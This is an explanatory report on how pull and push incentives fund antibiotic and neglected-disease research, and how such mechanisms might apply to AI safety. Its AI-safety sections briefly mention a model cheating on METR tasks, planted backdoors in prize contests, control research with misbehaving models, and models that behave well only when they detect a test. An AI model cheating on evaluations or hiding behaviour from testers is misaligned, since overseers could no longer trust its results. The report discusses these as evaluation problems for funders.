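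The FDA has approved more than 1,000 new chemical entities since 2008, and only 13 were for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026). That is about 1.3%, close to the 1.1% and 1.2% in the older counts of new chemical entities, so billions of dollars a year have not visibly raised the share. But this count leaves out vaccines and drugs approved only in other countries, and the share might have been lower without the money.

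### How much would be enough?

Neither kind of count shows how much research the world needs, so somebody has to set a target. At a United Nations meeting in September 2023, governments agreed to aim for $5 billion a year for tuberculosis research. Spending that year was $806 million, or 16% of the target, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and depends on such funding, so it has an interest in a high target.

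One way to set a target is to decide which products are missing and estimate the cost of developing them. In the earlier example of an imaginary antibiotic, projects cost about $35 million on average, including those that fail early, and 6.2% reach the market. Each approved drug therefore takes about 16 projects and $570 million. If health officials wanted six new antibiotics in ten years, funders would have to start 97 projects and spend $3.4 billion, or about $340 million a year. These figures leave out the cost of capital and the cost of finding the chemicals.

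The yearly cost is sensitive to the success rate. If half as many projects got through laboratory and animal work, it would rise to about $485 million. The target of six drugs depends on how fast resistance spreads, how many lives each drug would save and what else the money could buy, and no formula produces it.

Advocates sometimes cite the return on research instead. PATH and TB Alliance both use an estimate that each dollar spent on neglected disease research brings more than $400 in benefits to society. Even if that is right, it is an average, and the next dollar might achieve much less, so the estimate supports spending more but can't be used to work out how much more.

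### Existing counts of AI safety

AI safety has no equivalent of G-FINDER, which tracks funding for neglected disease research, but several people have counted parts of the field. The newest count of money, the *AI safety funder bulletin* from mid-2026, lists 11 charitable funders whose giving for 2025 adds up to about $550 million. About $400 million of that, or over 70%, came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Gates Foundation provided an even larger share of the charitable money for neglected disease research in 2023, 83% according to Impact Global Health, but governments paid for most of that research.

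The same funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, but this figure is much less reliable. The $350 million listed for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess based on the grants it had already announced. Some money also appears twice, because funders on the list give to one another.

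The newest count of people, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The figure for 2022 was 400. The estimates came from listing organisations and guessing what fraction of each one's staff worked on safety. One reader thought the total was much too low.

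| What was counted | Result | Date of count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from 11 charitable funders | About $550 million in 2025 | Mid-2026 | Published grants and estimates |
| Papers at three machine learning conferences | 999 in 2026, or 8.3% of those accepted | 2026 | A language model read titles and abstracts |
| Full-time workers | About 1,100 | September 2025 | Estimated share of staff at each organisation |
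| Papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 | 2024 | Researchers searched and sorted papers |
| All AI safety spending | About $9 million | 2017 | An estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity |

The last row comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The field certainly grew a great deal in the eight years between the first row and the last, but the two figures cover different things, so the sixtyfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of how much funding grew.

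People disagree about what counts as safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* covers only research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The conference count also includes work on human feedback and robustness, which companies often pay for anyway. Human feedback, robustness and oversight together make up 52% of the conference papers, so leaving out all three would cut the total by about half.

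The larger gap is company spending. AI companies do not publish their safety budgets, so the $550 million leaves them out, while the estimate of 1,100 workers includes some of their staff. Dividing the first figure by the second would therefore not give a meaningful amount per person. Companies provide only 15% of the money for neglected disease research, so G-FINDER would still be useful if they all refused to answer. A survey of AI safety without the companies might miss most of the spending.

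### What a survey would need from AI companies

An AI version of G-FINDER could adapt its three questions: whether the harm falls mainly on people outside the company, whether current methods deal with it badly, and whether companies would have too little commercial reason to work on it. It would then exclude research on making chatbots follow instructions, as G-FINDER excludes pneumonia drugs, but include multi-agent safety. Control research is a harder case because companies now need it to release their own models, and a committee would have to review its status every year as the market changed.

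Companies would have to report spending by project and describe each project in enough detail for outsiders to check whether it is safety research. Otherwise a company could count ordinary product work as safety research and appear to spend more on safety than it does. Companies would also have to report what they give to outside groups, so that the survey's staff could compare those figures with what the groups say they received.

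Computing would be the hardest cost to record. A safety team may spend more on running models than on salaries, and a single run may serve both safety and product development. Companies also give outside researchers free access to models. G-FINDER leaves out in-kind contributions, but a survey of AI safety that did the same would miss much of what companies provide.

G-FINDER keeps drug companies' spending confidential by adding their figures together and removing their names. This protects them less when few companies report. In 2022 only two small companies reported spending on bacterial pneumonia and meningitis, $22 million between them. The next year one reported nothing and the other did not take part, so the total fell to zero. If three large AI companies took part in a survey, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other two's combined spending. An independent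 body might have to publish ranges, or averages over several years.

Consumer prices would be a poor guide to inflation in this field. If competition for researchers doubled their pay, spending on salaries would double without any more work getting done. A survey should therefore also record the number of people working on each topic and the hours of computing they used.

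## Specifying the result to be rewarded

Putting some research in the wrong category makes a survey's total slightly wrong, but a funder who badly describes the result it will reward ends up paying the wrong people or nobody. Before offering a pull incentive, a funder therefore has to decide which problem matters, what would count as solving it, and who will judge whether it has been solved. The WHO has already done much of this work for antibiotics.

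### Ranking the bacteria

The WHO first published its list of priority bacteria in 2017 and revised it in 2024. Each entry pairs a bacterium with a type of drug that it resists, such as *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and carbapenems, strong antibiotics that hospitals keep for serious infections. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) describes how the WHO ranked the 24 pairs it started from in 2024.

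The WHO and its advisers rated each pair on eight criteria. They based four of the ratings mainly on data: the share of infected patients who die, the number of cases, the years people live with disability, and the ten-year trend in resistance. The other four needed more judgement: how easily the bacterium spreads, how well hospitals and communities can prevent infection, how many treatments still work, and whether the drugs in development will meet the need.

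Each criterion has fixed levels. Mortality is "high" if more than 30% of patients die and "low" if fewer than 5% do. For treatability, a bacterium gains points for each first-choice drug that guidelines recommend and loses points if resistance to those drugs is common or treatment is expensive. A bacterium with few points is hard to treat, so it ranks higher on the list.

The WHO surveyed 100 experts to decide how much each criterion should count, and 79 answered. The survey software showed them pairs of imaginary bacteria and asked which was more urgent. For example, one might kill a third of patients but respond to several drugs, while the other might kill few but resist nearly every drug. An expert who chose the second gave treatability more weight than mortality. Experts answered a median of 43 questions, and the software calculated the weights from their choices.

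Treatability received 21% of the total weight, mortality 16% and the state of drug development 8%. A bacterium rated worst on every criterion would score 100%. One rated worst on treatability and mortality, and best on everything else, would score 37%. Actual scores ranged from 84% for carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* to 28% for penicillin-resistant group B streptococci.

The WHO called the top quarter of the ranking critical, the middle half high priority and the bottom quarter medium priority. These tiers are relative, so a quarter of the bacteria would be critical even if all of them became easier to treat. The WHO also merged related bacteria and gave each group the rank of its highest member. Carbapenem-resistant members of the Enterobacterales, the order that includes *Klebsiella* and *E. coli*, ranked first, fifth and twelfth, so all three became critical, although the twelfth would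 have been high priority on its own.

The survey repeated two questions to check consistency. Of the 79 experts, 50 answered both consistently and 11 answered neither consistently. Experts from poorer countries gave less weight to treatability and more to the number of cases. The ranking hardly changed when Sati and colleagues recalculated it with the weights of different groups. This is good evidence that the weights do not matter much, but every recalculation used the same ratings. A group of 23 advisers settled the ratings for the four criteria that needed judgement, and an error in those ratings would have affected every version.

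The WHO's 2017 list had 25 entries. For 2024 the advisers dropped five, including a resistant form of *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, and added four. One of the new entries, rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis, was placed in the critical tier after a separate analysis. *Shigella* rose from medium to high priority, and carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a cause of hospital pneumonia, fell from critical to high. Sati and colleagues suggest that resistance may have declined in at least one region. But the WHO had also cut its criteria from ten to eight and redefined several of them, so a bacterium could change tier even if the disease had not changed.

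### Describing the drug

The list identifies the problem but does not describe a useful drug, so the WHO also writes target product profiles, which set out the minimum and preferred properties of a product that nobody has made yet. Its first set for antibiotics covered typhoid and related fevers, gonorrhoea, infections in newborns and urinary tract infections.

WHO (2026) published three more profiles on 11 March. They are for severe infections with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, such as bloodstream infections and hospital pneumonia; Gram-positive infections in critically ill patients and those with weakened immune systems; and bacterial meningitis, which kills about one patient in six. According to CIDRAP's *WHO releases guidance for urgently needed new antibiotics*, the profiles cover the intended patients, how the drug works and how patients take it, and set targets for safety,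 efficacy, access and price.

CARB-X, a Boston-based funder of early antibiotic research, has its own profile for Gram-negative pneumonia, one of the infections in the first WHO profile. The table gives the main requirements in CARB-X's *Target Product Profile* (2024).

| Property | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Pneumonia that patients catch in hospital or on a ventilator | The same, preferably with severe pneumonia from outside hospital |
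| Bacteria | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, including multidrug-resistant strains | Either *Pseudomonas* or Enterobacterales, preferably with several others |
| Patients | Adults | Adults, and children over one year old |
| Length of treatment | 10 to 14 days | 5 to 10 days |
| Form | Drip | Drip and pills |
| Efficacy | Equal to standard treatment | Equal or better |
| Safety margin | 3 times the effective dose | More than 5 times the effective dose |
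| Storage | At least 3 months at 4°C | At least 3 months at 4°C and at 25°C |
| Cost | Same as current treatment in rich countries | Cheap enough to make for sale in poorer countries |

A drug that killed *Klebsiella* but not *Pseudomonas* would meet the ideal requirement for bacteria but fail the minimum one. This may be a drafting mistake, but it could matter a great deal to a company with such a drug, because *Klebsiella* is at the top of the WHO's ranking and *Pseudomonas* has just moved down. The efficacy requirement is modest enough that a drug only as good as existing ones would pass, which suits the non-inferiority trials that antibiotic companies usually run.

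Developers can use a target product profile to drop an unsuitable compound before they spend money on trials, and regulators and funders can use it to agree on what they want. John Rex, a drug company's chief medical officer, called the WHO's profiles "entirely aspirational" in AMR.Solutions' *WHO new TPPs for antibacterial agents* (2026). He added that the profiles support the scoring systems that governments are developing for pull incentives, such as the one that sets England's subscription payments.

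The priority list already affects investment. AMR.Solutions reports that the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotics in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, favours drugs against bacteria that the WHO or another public health body has prioritised. The drug should also reduce deaths and be either novel or clearly more useful than existing treatments. A company working on *Helicobacter pylori* could cite the WHO's list in its application until the 2024 revision removed the bacterium.

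### A legal test and a list

The European Union plans to reward new antimicrobials with transferable exclusivity vouchers. Each voucher gives one medicine an extra year of protection from generic competition and can be sold to another company. A law firm's summary on Mondaq quotes the definition of a "priority antimicrobial" in EU negotiators' compromise text. The drug must work against a multidrug-resistant organism, and the data must show "a significant clinical benefit with regard to antimicrobial resistance". It must also either work in a distinctly different way from every antimicrobial authorised in the EU or contain a new active substance that treats a serious or life-threatening infection.

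A legislature could instead list the diseases that qualify. The United States does this for its tropical disease priority review vouchers, but it also requires an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. The table compares the EU test with a list without that condition.

| Candidate drug | EU test | Plain list of diseases |
|---|---|---|
| An old drug in a more convenient pill, for a listed disease | Fails, because neither the mechanism nor the substance is new | Passes |
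| A new drug for a listed disease whose bacteria are not resistant | Fails | Passes |
| A new substance from an old chemical family, for resistant pneumonia | Passes if assessors find a significant benefit | Passes if pneumonia is on the list |
| A new substance against a deadly resistant infection that appeared after the law | Passes if assessors find a significant benefit | Fails until lawmakers add the infection |

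Under the list, some drugs that add little earn a reward, while drugs for problems that nobody foresaw do not. The EU test avoids both faults by leaving more to the judgment of assessors at the European Medicines Agency, but this means a company cannot be sure of the reward when it starts work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a voucher is worth $400 million and the company sees an even chance that the assessors will find the benefit too small. The voucher's expected value is then only $200 million when the company decides whether to begin. This weakens the incentive, yet saves the public nothing if the drug does qualify.

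Iterum's pill Orlynvah would have been a hard case. It stops bacteria from building their cell walls, as penicillin does, so it could not qualify through its mechanism. Its active substance was new, but the FDA approved it for uncomplicated urinary infections, and European assessors would have had to decide whether those are serious. The wording was also a political choice. The European Commission and Parliament had proposed broader definitions, but member states' governments largely obtained the narrower one they preferred.

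### What a funder can safely promise to pay for

A specification is good enough to base a reward on if the result is measurable, would be hard for entrants to fake, will still matter when it is delivered, and will have an independent judge.

Some criteria in the CARB-X profile are easy to measure. For example, any competent laboratory can check whether a powder remains stable for three months at 4°C. But the profile also includes a "clean safety profile", and two honest experts could disagree about whether a product has one. Relying on such judgement is tolerable in a grant application, where the applicant risks a few weeks' work, but a team competing for a prize may risk years.

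XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize contests, reportedly added rules midway through an earlier competition, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the written requirements, but the judges applied their own standards and awarded no grand prize. Even if the judges were right about the entries, teams that hear about this have reason to trust the next prize offer less. XPRIZE's current desalination contest has some clear targets, such as producing 100,000 litres of water a day for a month. But the final prize depends on sustainability as well as cost, and the guidelines don't specify how the judges will weigh the different parts of sustainability.

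Delaney's *AI safety prizes* warns that entrants will exploit badly written conditions for a large prize. Drug trials have some natural protection against this. A company can choose patients who make its drug look better, but the drug cannot detect which patients are in the trial, and regulators can inspect the records.

The result must stay relevant throughout a drug's development, which may take ten years, but the WHO changed its list of priority bacteria after seven. Each new drug also makes the list out of date, because it improves a bacterium's ratings for treatability and drug development. A funder can protect companies by fixing the version of the list that applies on the day they sign, but it may then pay for a drug that is no longer urgent.

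Medicine has independent judges because governments already required them for safety. A drug that wins a reward has usually been reviewed by the FDA or its European counterpart, so the funder only has to add conditions that those regulators don't check. The purchase scheme for pneumococcal vaccine, for example, set its own target product profile in addition to the usual approvals.

### Testing AI safety against the same conditions

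AI researchers have many tests with numerical scores, but a score is useful to a funder only if the funder and the researchers agree on how to produce it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. If a contract had promised money for a score of 90% and named only the test, the two sides could reasonably have disagreed about whether the money was owed.

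METR had a similar problem in June 2026, when it estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended on how METR counted the model's cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. A prize contract would have to state in advance whether an attempt that involves cheating counts as a failure, and how the judges will detect cheating.

Unlike drugs, AI models can also learn the answers to a test. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A prize based on that test could have paid for memorized solutions and denied payment for correct ones.

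AI tests also go out of date much faster than the WHO's list. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, according to the news outlet QbitAI. A funder who had offered a prize in 2025 for solving half of that tier would have paid within 14 months for progress that companies were making anyway.

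These are tests of ability, but the same thing can happen with safety tests that track ability. A prize for high scores on TruthfulQA, one such test, would probably have gone to whoever had the most capable model. A funder could reduce this risk by rewarding how much a method improves a fixed model, and by using secret test questions that change each round.

Independent judging is the hardest condition for AI safety to meet. No agency approves AI models as the FDA approves drugs. Outside testers often need the companies' cooperation to examine the strongest models, and those companies may be competing for the reward.

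### Which safety goals a funder could specify

Formal proofs meet the conditions best. A team could prove, for example, that a program never sends a file outside a company's network without permission. Another program can then check every step of the proof, so the judge does not have to assess the team or its methods. Proofs also suit prizes because finding one can take far longer than checking it. But a proof covers only the statement that the funder wrote down. Nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a chatbot to do no harm, and a proof about the network would not prevent harm in other ways.

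Delaney thinks the most promising target for a prize is hardware for verifying how companies use their computers. One proposal is a device that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. A funder could specify the device's price, its effect on speed and the chips it must fit, and could hire engineers to try to defeat it. If they failed, that would show only that those engineers could not defeat it in the time they had, so the contract would have to set their budget and skills. Chips also change quickly, so a device designed for today's chips may not fit those in use when a team delivers it.

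A funder can also plant a behaviour in a model and pay whoever finds it. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the trigger for a backdoor planted in a model. The organisers know the right answer, so judging is simple, and they can plant a new behaviour for each round. But a method that finds planted behaviours may miss those that arise by accident in training. Delaney adds that researchers change direction so often that a prize for a particular approach to interpretability could be irrelevant within a year.

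Results in control research, which aims to limit what a misbehaving model can do, are somewhat harder to specify. A prize might require a weak supervising model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one that researchers had trained to misbehave, with a minimum success rate and a fixed computing budget. The funder would also have to limit false alarms, or a supervisor that flagged everything would win. The agent-safety test R-Judge has a similar weakness. The prize's usefulness would still depend on whether the misbehaving model resembled the ones people will eventually need to control.

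General alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, meets almost none of the conditions. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the test. Delaney doubts that anyone can write detailed technical conditions even for narrow parts of the problem, and suggests that a diverse panel of researchers could decide whether somebody had solved it. The panel would need strong evidence that the solution would work on systems more capable than any it had seen, and entrants might learn to please the panel instead of solving the problem. Progress will probably come in many small steps by different teams, most of which would earn nothing from one large prize at the end.

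## Paying for the work in advance: grants, equity and non-profit developers

Push funding pays for the small steps that a single large prize would leave unrewarded, and the funder doesn't have to describe the final result in advance. But the funder has to pick the teams, decide when to stop paying them, and hope somebody else takes over when its money runs out. In medicine, push funders give grants in stages, pay non-profits to develop drugs, or buy shares in small companies.

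### Grants in stages

CARB-X funds antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostic tests from early chemistry to the first human trials. The US government and Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, helped start it in 2016, and six of the G7 governments now contribute. CARB-X announces which kinds of product it wants, asks outside experts to review the applications and makes the final choice itself.

By 2021 CARB-X had received more than 1,100 applications and funded 92 projects, according to CIDRAP's *At 5 years, CARB-X celebrates progress on antibiotic development* (2021). *Accelerating global antibacterial innovation to combating AMR* (Alm, 2025) reported that nearly half of the applications came from firms with fewer than ten employees, and that 37% of the companies that applied in the early years no longer existed.

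CARB-X gives developers more money only after they reach agreed milestones, requires them to pay part of the cost, and takes no shares in return. In November 2026 it gave a University of New South Wales team $853,000 to work on a new class of antibiotic. LimmaTech has received $27 million since 2017 for a vaccine against *Staphylococcus aureus*, which it first gave to trial participants in 2025.

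By the end of 2025 CARB-X had awarded $613.6 million to the developers of 121 projects, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Technical experts, administration and pending awards brought the total to about $731 million. Twenty-four of the projects had reached human trials, so the total comes to about $30 million for each project that got that far. In the earlier example of an imaginary antibiotic, laboratory and animal work cost about $40 million for each drug that entered trials.

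That comparison makes CARB-X look better than it should, because its total leaves out what developers paid and up to $10 million a year in laboratory services from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. But some of the remaining projects will still reach trials. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2026), a Danish charity that helps to fund CARB-X, put the number remaining at 29 that November.

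Few of the products have reached patients. Kevin Outterson, who runs CARB-X, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that two diagnostics and one antibiotic were on the market, whereas the CARB-X website lists three diagnostics. A marketed product can also be only loosely related to the work CARB-X funded. In its annual report, CARB-X celebrates a home test for sexually transmitted infections in women, but it had paid the manufacturer to work on urine samples and on detecting resistance.

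The best evidence that the grants made a difference is an evaluation in *Health Affairs Scholar*, which CARB-X (2026) publicised in July. Researchers found that the odds of reaching human trials were nearly five times as high for funded projects as for unfunded projects of similar quality. CARB-X's headline was "five times more likely", which is a stronger claim. If 10% of unfunded projects reached trials, their odds would be 1 to 9. Five times those odds is 5 to 9, or a 36% chance, which is 3.6 times as likely.

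The estimate may also be too high if CARB-X's reviewers noticed strengths that the researchers could not measure. Funded projects and companies were more likely to still be operating, but the difference was not statistically significant.

BARDA, the US agency that helped pay for Achaogen's Zemdri, mostly supports later and more expensive work. Its contracts usually cover a first period, with options for more that it can leave unused if the results disappoint. According to CARB-X, BARDA has invested more than $2.7 billion in over 190 antimicrobial products since 2010, and the FDA has approved six of the antibiotics and cleared ten of the diagnostics.

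Dividing the whole sum by the six antibiotics gives $450 million each. This overstates BARDA's cost per antibiotic, since the money also paid for diagnostics and products still in development. The figure excludes what the companies spent. BARDA also helps to fund CARB-X, so the two organisations' results may overlap.

### Drug development without shareholders

DNDi chooses its own projects and arranges for universities, hospitals and drug companies to do parts of the work. Médecins Sans Frontières, which helped found it, and some governments, including Britain's and Switzerland's, still give it money for general use, according to Patton. DNDi can drop a weak compound and move that money to a better one, which a company with a single product cannot do.

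DNDi had delivered eight treatments by April 2021 and fourteen by May 2026. It aims to reach 25 by 2028, 25 years after its founding, but at its recent pace it would reach about 16. Several of the fourteen are new combinations or forms of existing drugs, which cost much less to develop than a new chemical.

Fexinidazole, the sleeping sickness pill, was closer to a new drug, although DNDi did not have to discover it. Its researchers found the compound, which a company had abandoned, while searching through old ones in 2005. DNDi organised the animal studies and human trials, and Sanofi made the pills and applied to the regulators. The European Medicines Agency gave the drug a favourable opinion in 2018, and the FDA approved it in 2021. Sanofi supplies the drug free through the WHO, so sales never had to cover the cost of the research.

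A non-profit's cost for one successful drug can't be compared directly with a commercial estimate, because they leave out different costs. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, cite estimates of $673 million to $1.86 billion for a typical antimicrobial. The table shows how much the imaginary antibiotic's cost depends on what the figure includes.

| What the figure includes | Cost per approved drug |
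|---|---|
| The successful drug only | $163 million |
| The successful drug and the failures | $570 million |
| The same, with capital at 3% a year, as for a government | $670 million |
| The same, with capital at 11% a year, as for a company | $1,040 million |

The first row is the closest match to a non-profit's costs, because both count only the successful drug. DNDi screens millions of compounds to find a handful worth developing, and the accounts for fexinidazole leave out DNDi's spending on the rest. They would also leave out the original company's chemistry and the work of Sanofi's staff and factories. Commercial estimates usually include failures and the cost of capital, but they seldom show how much public agencies paid.

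Some of the saving is real, because donors don't expect a return on their money. On these figures, financing a drug at 3% instead of 11% saves about $370 million per approval. Reviving an abandoned compound also saves money, but only while good ones remain.

The WHO and DNDi set up GARDP to develop antibiotics in a similar way. GARDP ran the final trial of zoliflodacin, a single-dose oral treatment for gonorrhoea, which the FDA approved in 2025, according to Outterson. Innoviva, which bought Entasis, holds the rights in most rich countries, and GARDP holds them in most poorer ones.

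GARDP has also signed a preliminary agreement to develop Debio 1453, another gonorrhoea drug. CARB-X has put $19 million into it since 2017, and the drug's owner, Debiopharm, started the first human trial in 2025. GARDP would take over the drug at about the point where CARB-X's support normally ends.

### Buying shares in small companies

Most drugs don't have the support of a non-profit developer like GARDP, so small companies have to find investors for the expensive trials. In 2020 a group of large drug companies, with the WHO and the European Investment Bank, announced the AMR Action Fund, which was to invest $1 billion at this stage. The fund buys shares in companies its managers choose. It can refuse to invest more if a trial's results are poor, but it recovers its money only if someone later buys the shares for at least what it paid.

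The fund aimed to support two to four new treatments, which seems realistic given the imaginary antibiotic's costs. From the start of Phase 2, each approval costs about $270 million including failures, so $1 billion would pay for between three and four.

In 2025 the fund joined other investors in putting $78 million into Peptilogics, which is testing a drug against infections around artificial joints. It also helped lead a $43 million investment in Pattern Biosciences, which is developing a rapid test for the bacteria that cause pneumonia. CARB-X had already supported both companies.

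This kind of investment pays for trials but doesn't raise sales after approval. Suppose grants covered the full cost of the imaginary antibiotic up to some point, and investors who wanted an 11% annual return paid for the rest. The drug would need the following peak sales for those investors to break even.

| Grants cover all costs up to | Peak yearly sales needed |
|---|---|
| No grants | $288 million |
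| The end of Phase 1 | $114 million |
| The end of Phase 2 | $77 million |
| Approval | $21 million |

Grants that pay for research up to the end of Phase 1, roughly the range that CARB-X covers, cut the sales that investors need by 60%. But the average recent antibiotic has sales of $46 million a year, which would still be too little to attract them. The median one has sales of $16 million a year and would not be worth selling even if grants had paid for all the research.

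### The cliff after approval

Anand Anandkumar runs Bugworks, an Indian company that has received $13.4 million from CARB-X for an antibiotic in early human trials. He told Humphreys (2023), in *Antibacterial innovation*, that developing and launching an antibiotic is "like climbing a mountain and then going over a cliff". Push funding ends at about the time a company has to start paying for a sales force, a factory and the follow-up studies regulators require.

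Outterson told the senators that the FDA had approved only eleven antibiotics from small companies in the past decade. In every case, he said, the company had gone bankrupt or the investors who paid for the research had lost heavily. Zemdri and Orlynvah are on his list, and so is zoliflodacin, which had been approved for less than a year. He was arguing for a subscription scheme, so he had a reason to present the record as bleakly as possible.

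Patients don't always lose access to a drug when its investors lose money. Cipla, for example, took over Zemdri. A buyer who gets a drug cheaply can make money from small sales because it doesn't have to recover the research costs. But the original investors have paid for a drug that somebody else profits from, and they are unlikely to make a similar investment again.

### Does grant money attract private money?

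A grant could crowd out private investment by paying for work that investors would have funded anyway. It could also attract investment by producing data and showing that experts thought well of the project. In a 2025 survey by CARB-X, 60% of developers said its support had given them access to other capital. The developers were answering a funder they depended on, and could not know what they would have raised without it.

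The deals that CARB-X cites are more informative, and they suggest that grants often attract other mission-driven funders. The AMR Action Fund, which exists to invest in this field, took part in the Peptilogics and Pattern deals. SNIPR Biome raised €35 million for several products, including one against *E. coli* infections in cancer patients, from investors that included the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and a German government innovation agency. Ordinary venture funds joined some of these deals, so CARB-X did bring in private money, but charities and governments provided part of the funding that followed its grants.

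Venture capital for the field as a whole has not recovered. *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* reports that antimicrobial research received $1.8 billion of $38 billion in venture investment between 2003 and 2013, or nearly 5%. Antibacterial companies received 0.6% in 2024, but the two figures cover different groups of companies, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Poor sales explain the fall better than crowding out does, since investors had turned away from antibiotics before CARB-X existed. Crowding out is more plausible at the few companies that could have raised money on their own, and CARB-X limits it by requiring developers to share the cost.

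### Budget cuts since 2025

American cuts have fallen mainly on research at the earliest stage. The NIH made 7,400 fewer grants in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*. Part of the decline comes from a rule that the agency must set aside the whole cost of some multi-year grants at the start. Senator Tammy Baldwin estimated that this had made $2.5 billion unavailable for other grants, enough for more than 2,000 of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. The agency therefore commits money for later years before seeing the first year's results, whereas CARB-X waits for each milestone.

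Fewer early projects will mean fewer drugs, but only after a long delay. CARB-X estimates that over 15 to 20 years, it takes more than 4,000 basic research projects to produce about 200 preclinical projects, then 30 drugs in human trials and finally six valuable new treatments. The number of antibiotics in trials could therefore hold steady for years after the cuts.

The cuts also threaten the staff who run the programmes. The NIH workforce has shrunk by about 20% since January 2025, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026). Senator Patty Murray said in May 2026 that at least eight of NIAID's ten most senior officials had left their posts. CARB-X's developers use laboratory services that NIAID provides, so they could lose support that is not counted in CARB-X's own budget.

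Foundations and other governments have replaced some of the money. In 2026 Wellcome promised CARB-X up to $60 million over three years, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four. Together these come to at most about $35 million a year, compared with the average of about $65 million a year that CARB-X has awarded. The European Commission also gave €30 million to CARB-X and GARDP jointly. The Gates Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome announced $60 million for 18 projects in the earlier search for new kinds of drug (*New Global Consortium Aims to Transform Antibiotic Discovery*, 2026). The projects were chosen from more than 500 proposals, and their teams must share their data.

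Neglected diseases have attracted less money. Congress cut the State Department's global health programmes by 6% for 2026, and neglected tropical diseases were among the areas cut, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). That money mostly pays for delivering treatments, so a non-profit could develop a drug that nobody will distribute.

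### When push funding worked

Push funding has worked best when the funder could check progress at each stage. Tests can show whether a compound protects infected animals at a safe dose, so CARB-X can refuse to pay for the next step without reassessing the whole project. The funder also needs experts who understand the results. CARB-X has spent about $49 million on them, and 72% of the developers in its survey called its non-financial help critical.

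The successful projects also had another funder ready when the first one's role ended. Sanofi registered fexinidazole and now donates it, and the AMR Action Fund invested in two companies that CARB-X had helped. According to Outterson, 13 of the developers CARB-X had funded, across 124 projects, had found partners for later development by August 2026. Some projects are still too early to need a partner, but a funder that pays only for the early stages should expect many good projects to stop when its funding ends.

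Approved drugs were most likely to stay in supply when nobody needed the sales to repay the research. This was true of fexinidazole because donors had covered DNDi's costs and Sanofi was willing to give the drug away. Zemdri's sales still had to repay research costs, although BARDA had paid for part of its development.

Funding also has to last as long as the work, and some of it has to come without conditions. Donors rarely pay for the preliminary studies that a developer needs before it can propose a project to them. Sanofi received a valuable regulatory voucher for registering fexinidazole and gave DNDi €39 million for it. Cao told Patton that DNDi was using part of this money to start work on medicines to prevent severe dengue.

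## Promising to buy: advance market commitments

A grant can help a company win approval for a product, but it does not solve the hold-up problem, in which a strong buyer forces down the price after the company has spent its money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine factory costs $300 million and makes 30 million doses a year for ten years, and that each dose costs another $2 to make. The factory adds $1 to the cost of each dose, so the company needs $3 a dose to break even, ignoring interest. If the vaccine is worth $10 a dose to the buyer, both sides gain from any price between $3 and $10. But once the factory exists, the company would rather accept $2.50 than close it, even though it would recover only half of the $300 million. A company that expects to get $2.50 will not build the factory, and the buyer goes without the vaccine.

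If the buyer commits in advance to paying $3.50, the company can expect to make $150 million over the ten years. The promise has to be binding, because the buyer will be just as tempted to pay $2.50 once the factory is running. An advance market commitment (AMC) is such a promise, open to any supplier whose product meets the specification.

The hold-up problem also makes companies build factories that are too small, and a bonus on each dose does not fix this. If a $1.5 billion fund paid a single supplier an extra $3.50 a dose, the fund would cover about 430 million doses. The company would collect all the money in about 14 years if its factory made 30 million doses a year, and in about seven if it made 60 million. Since the larger factory would only bring in the same total sooner, the company may prefer the smaller one. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, therefore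 recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the yearly quantity it promises to supply. The first AMC for a vaccine, which all three economists helped to design, worked this way.

### The pneumococcal commitment

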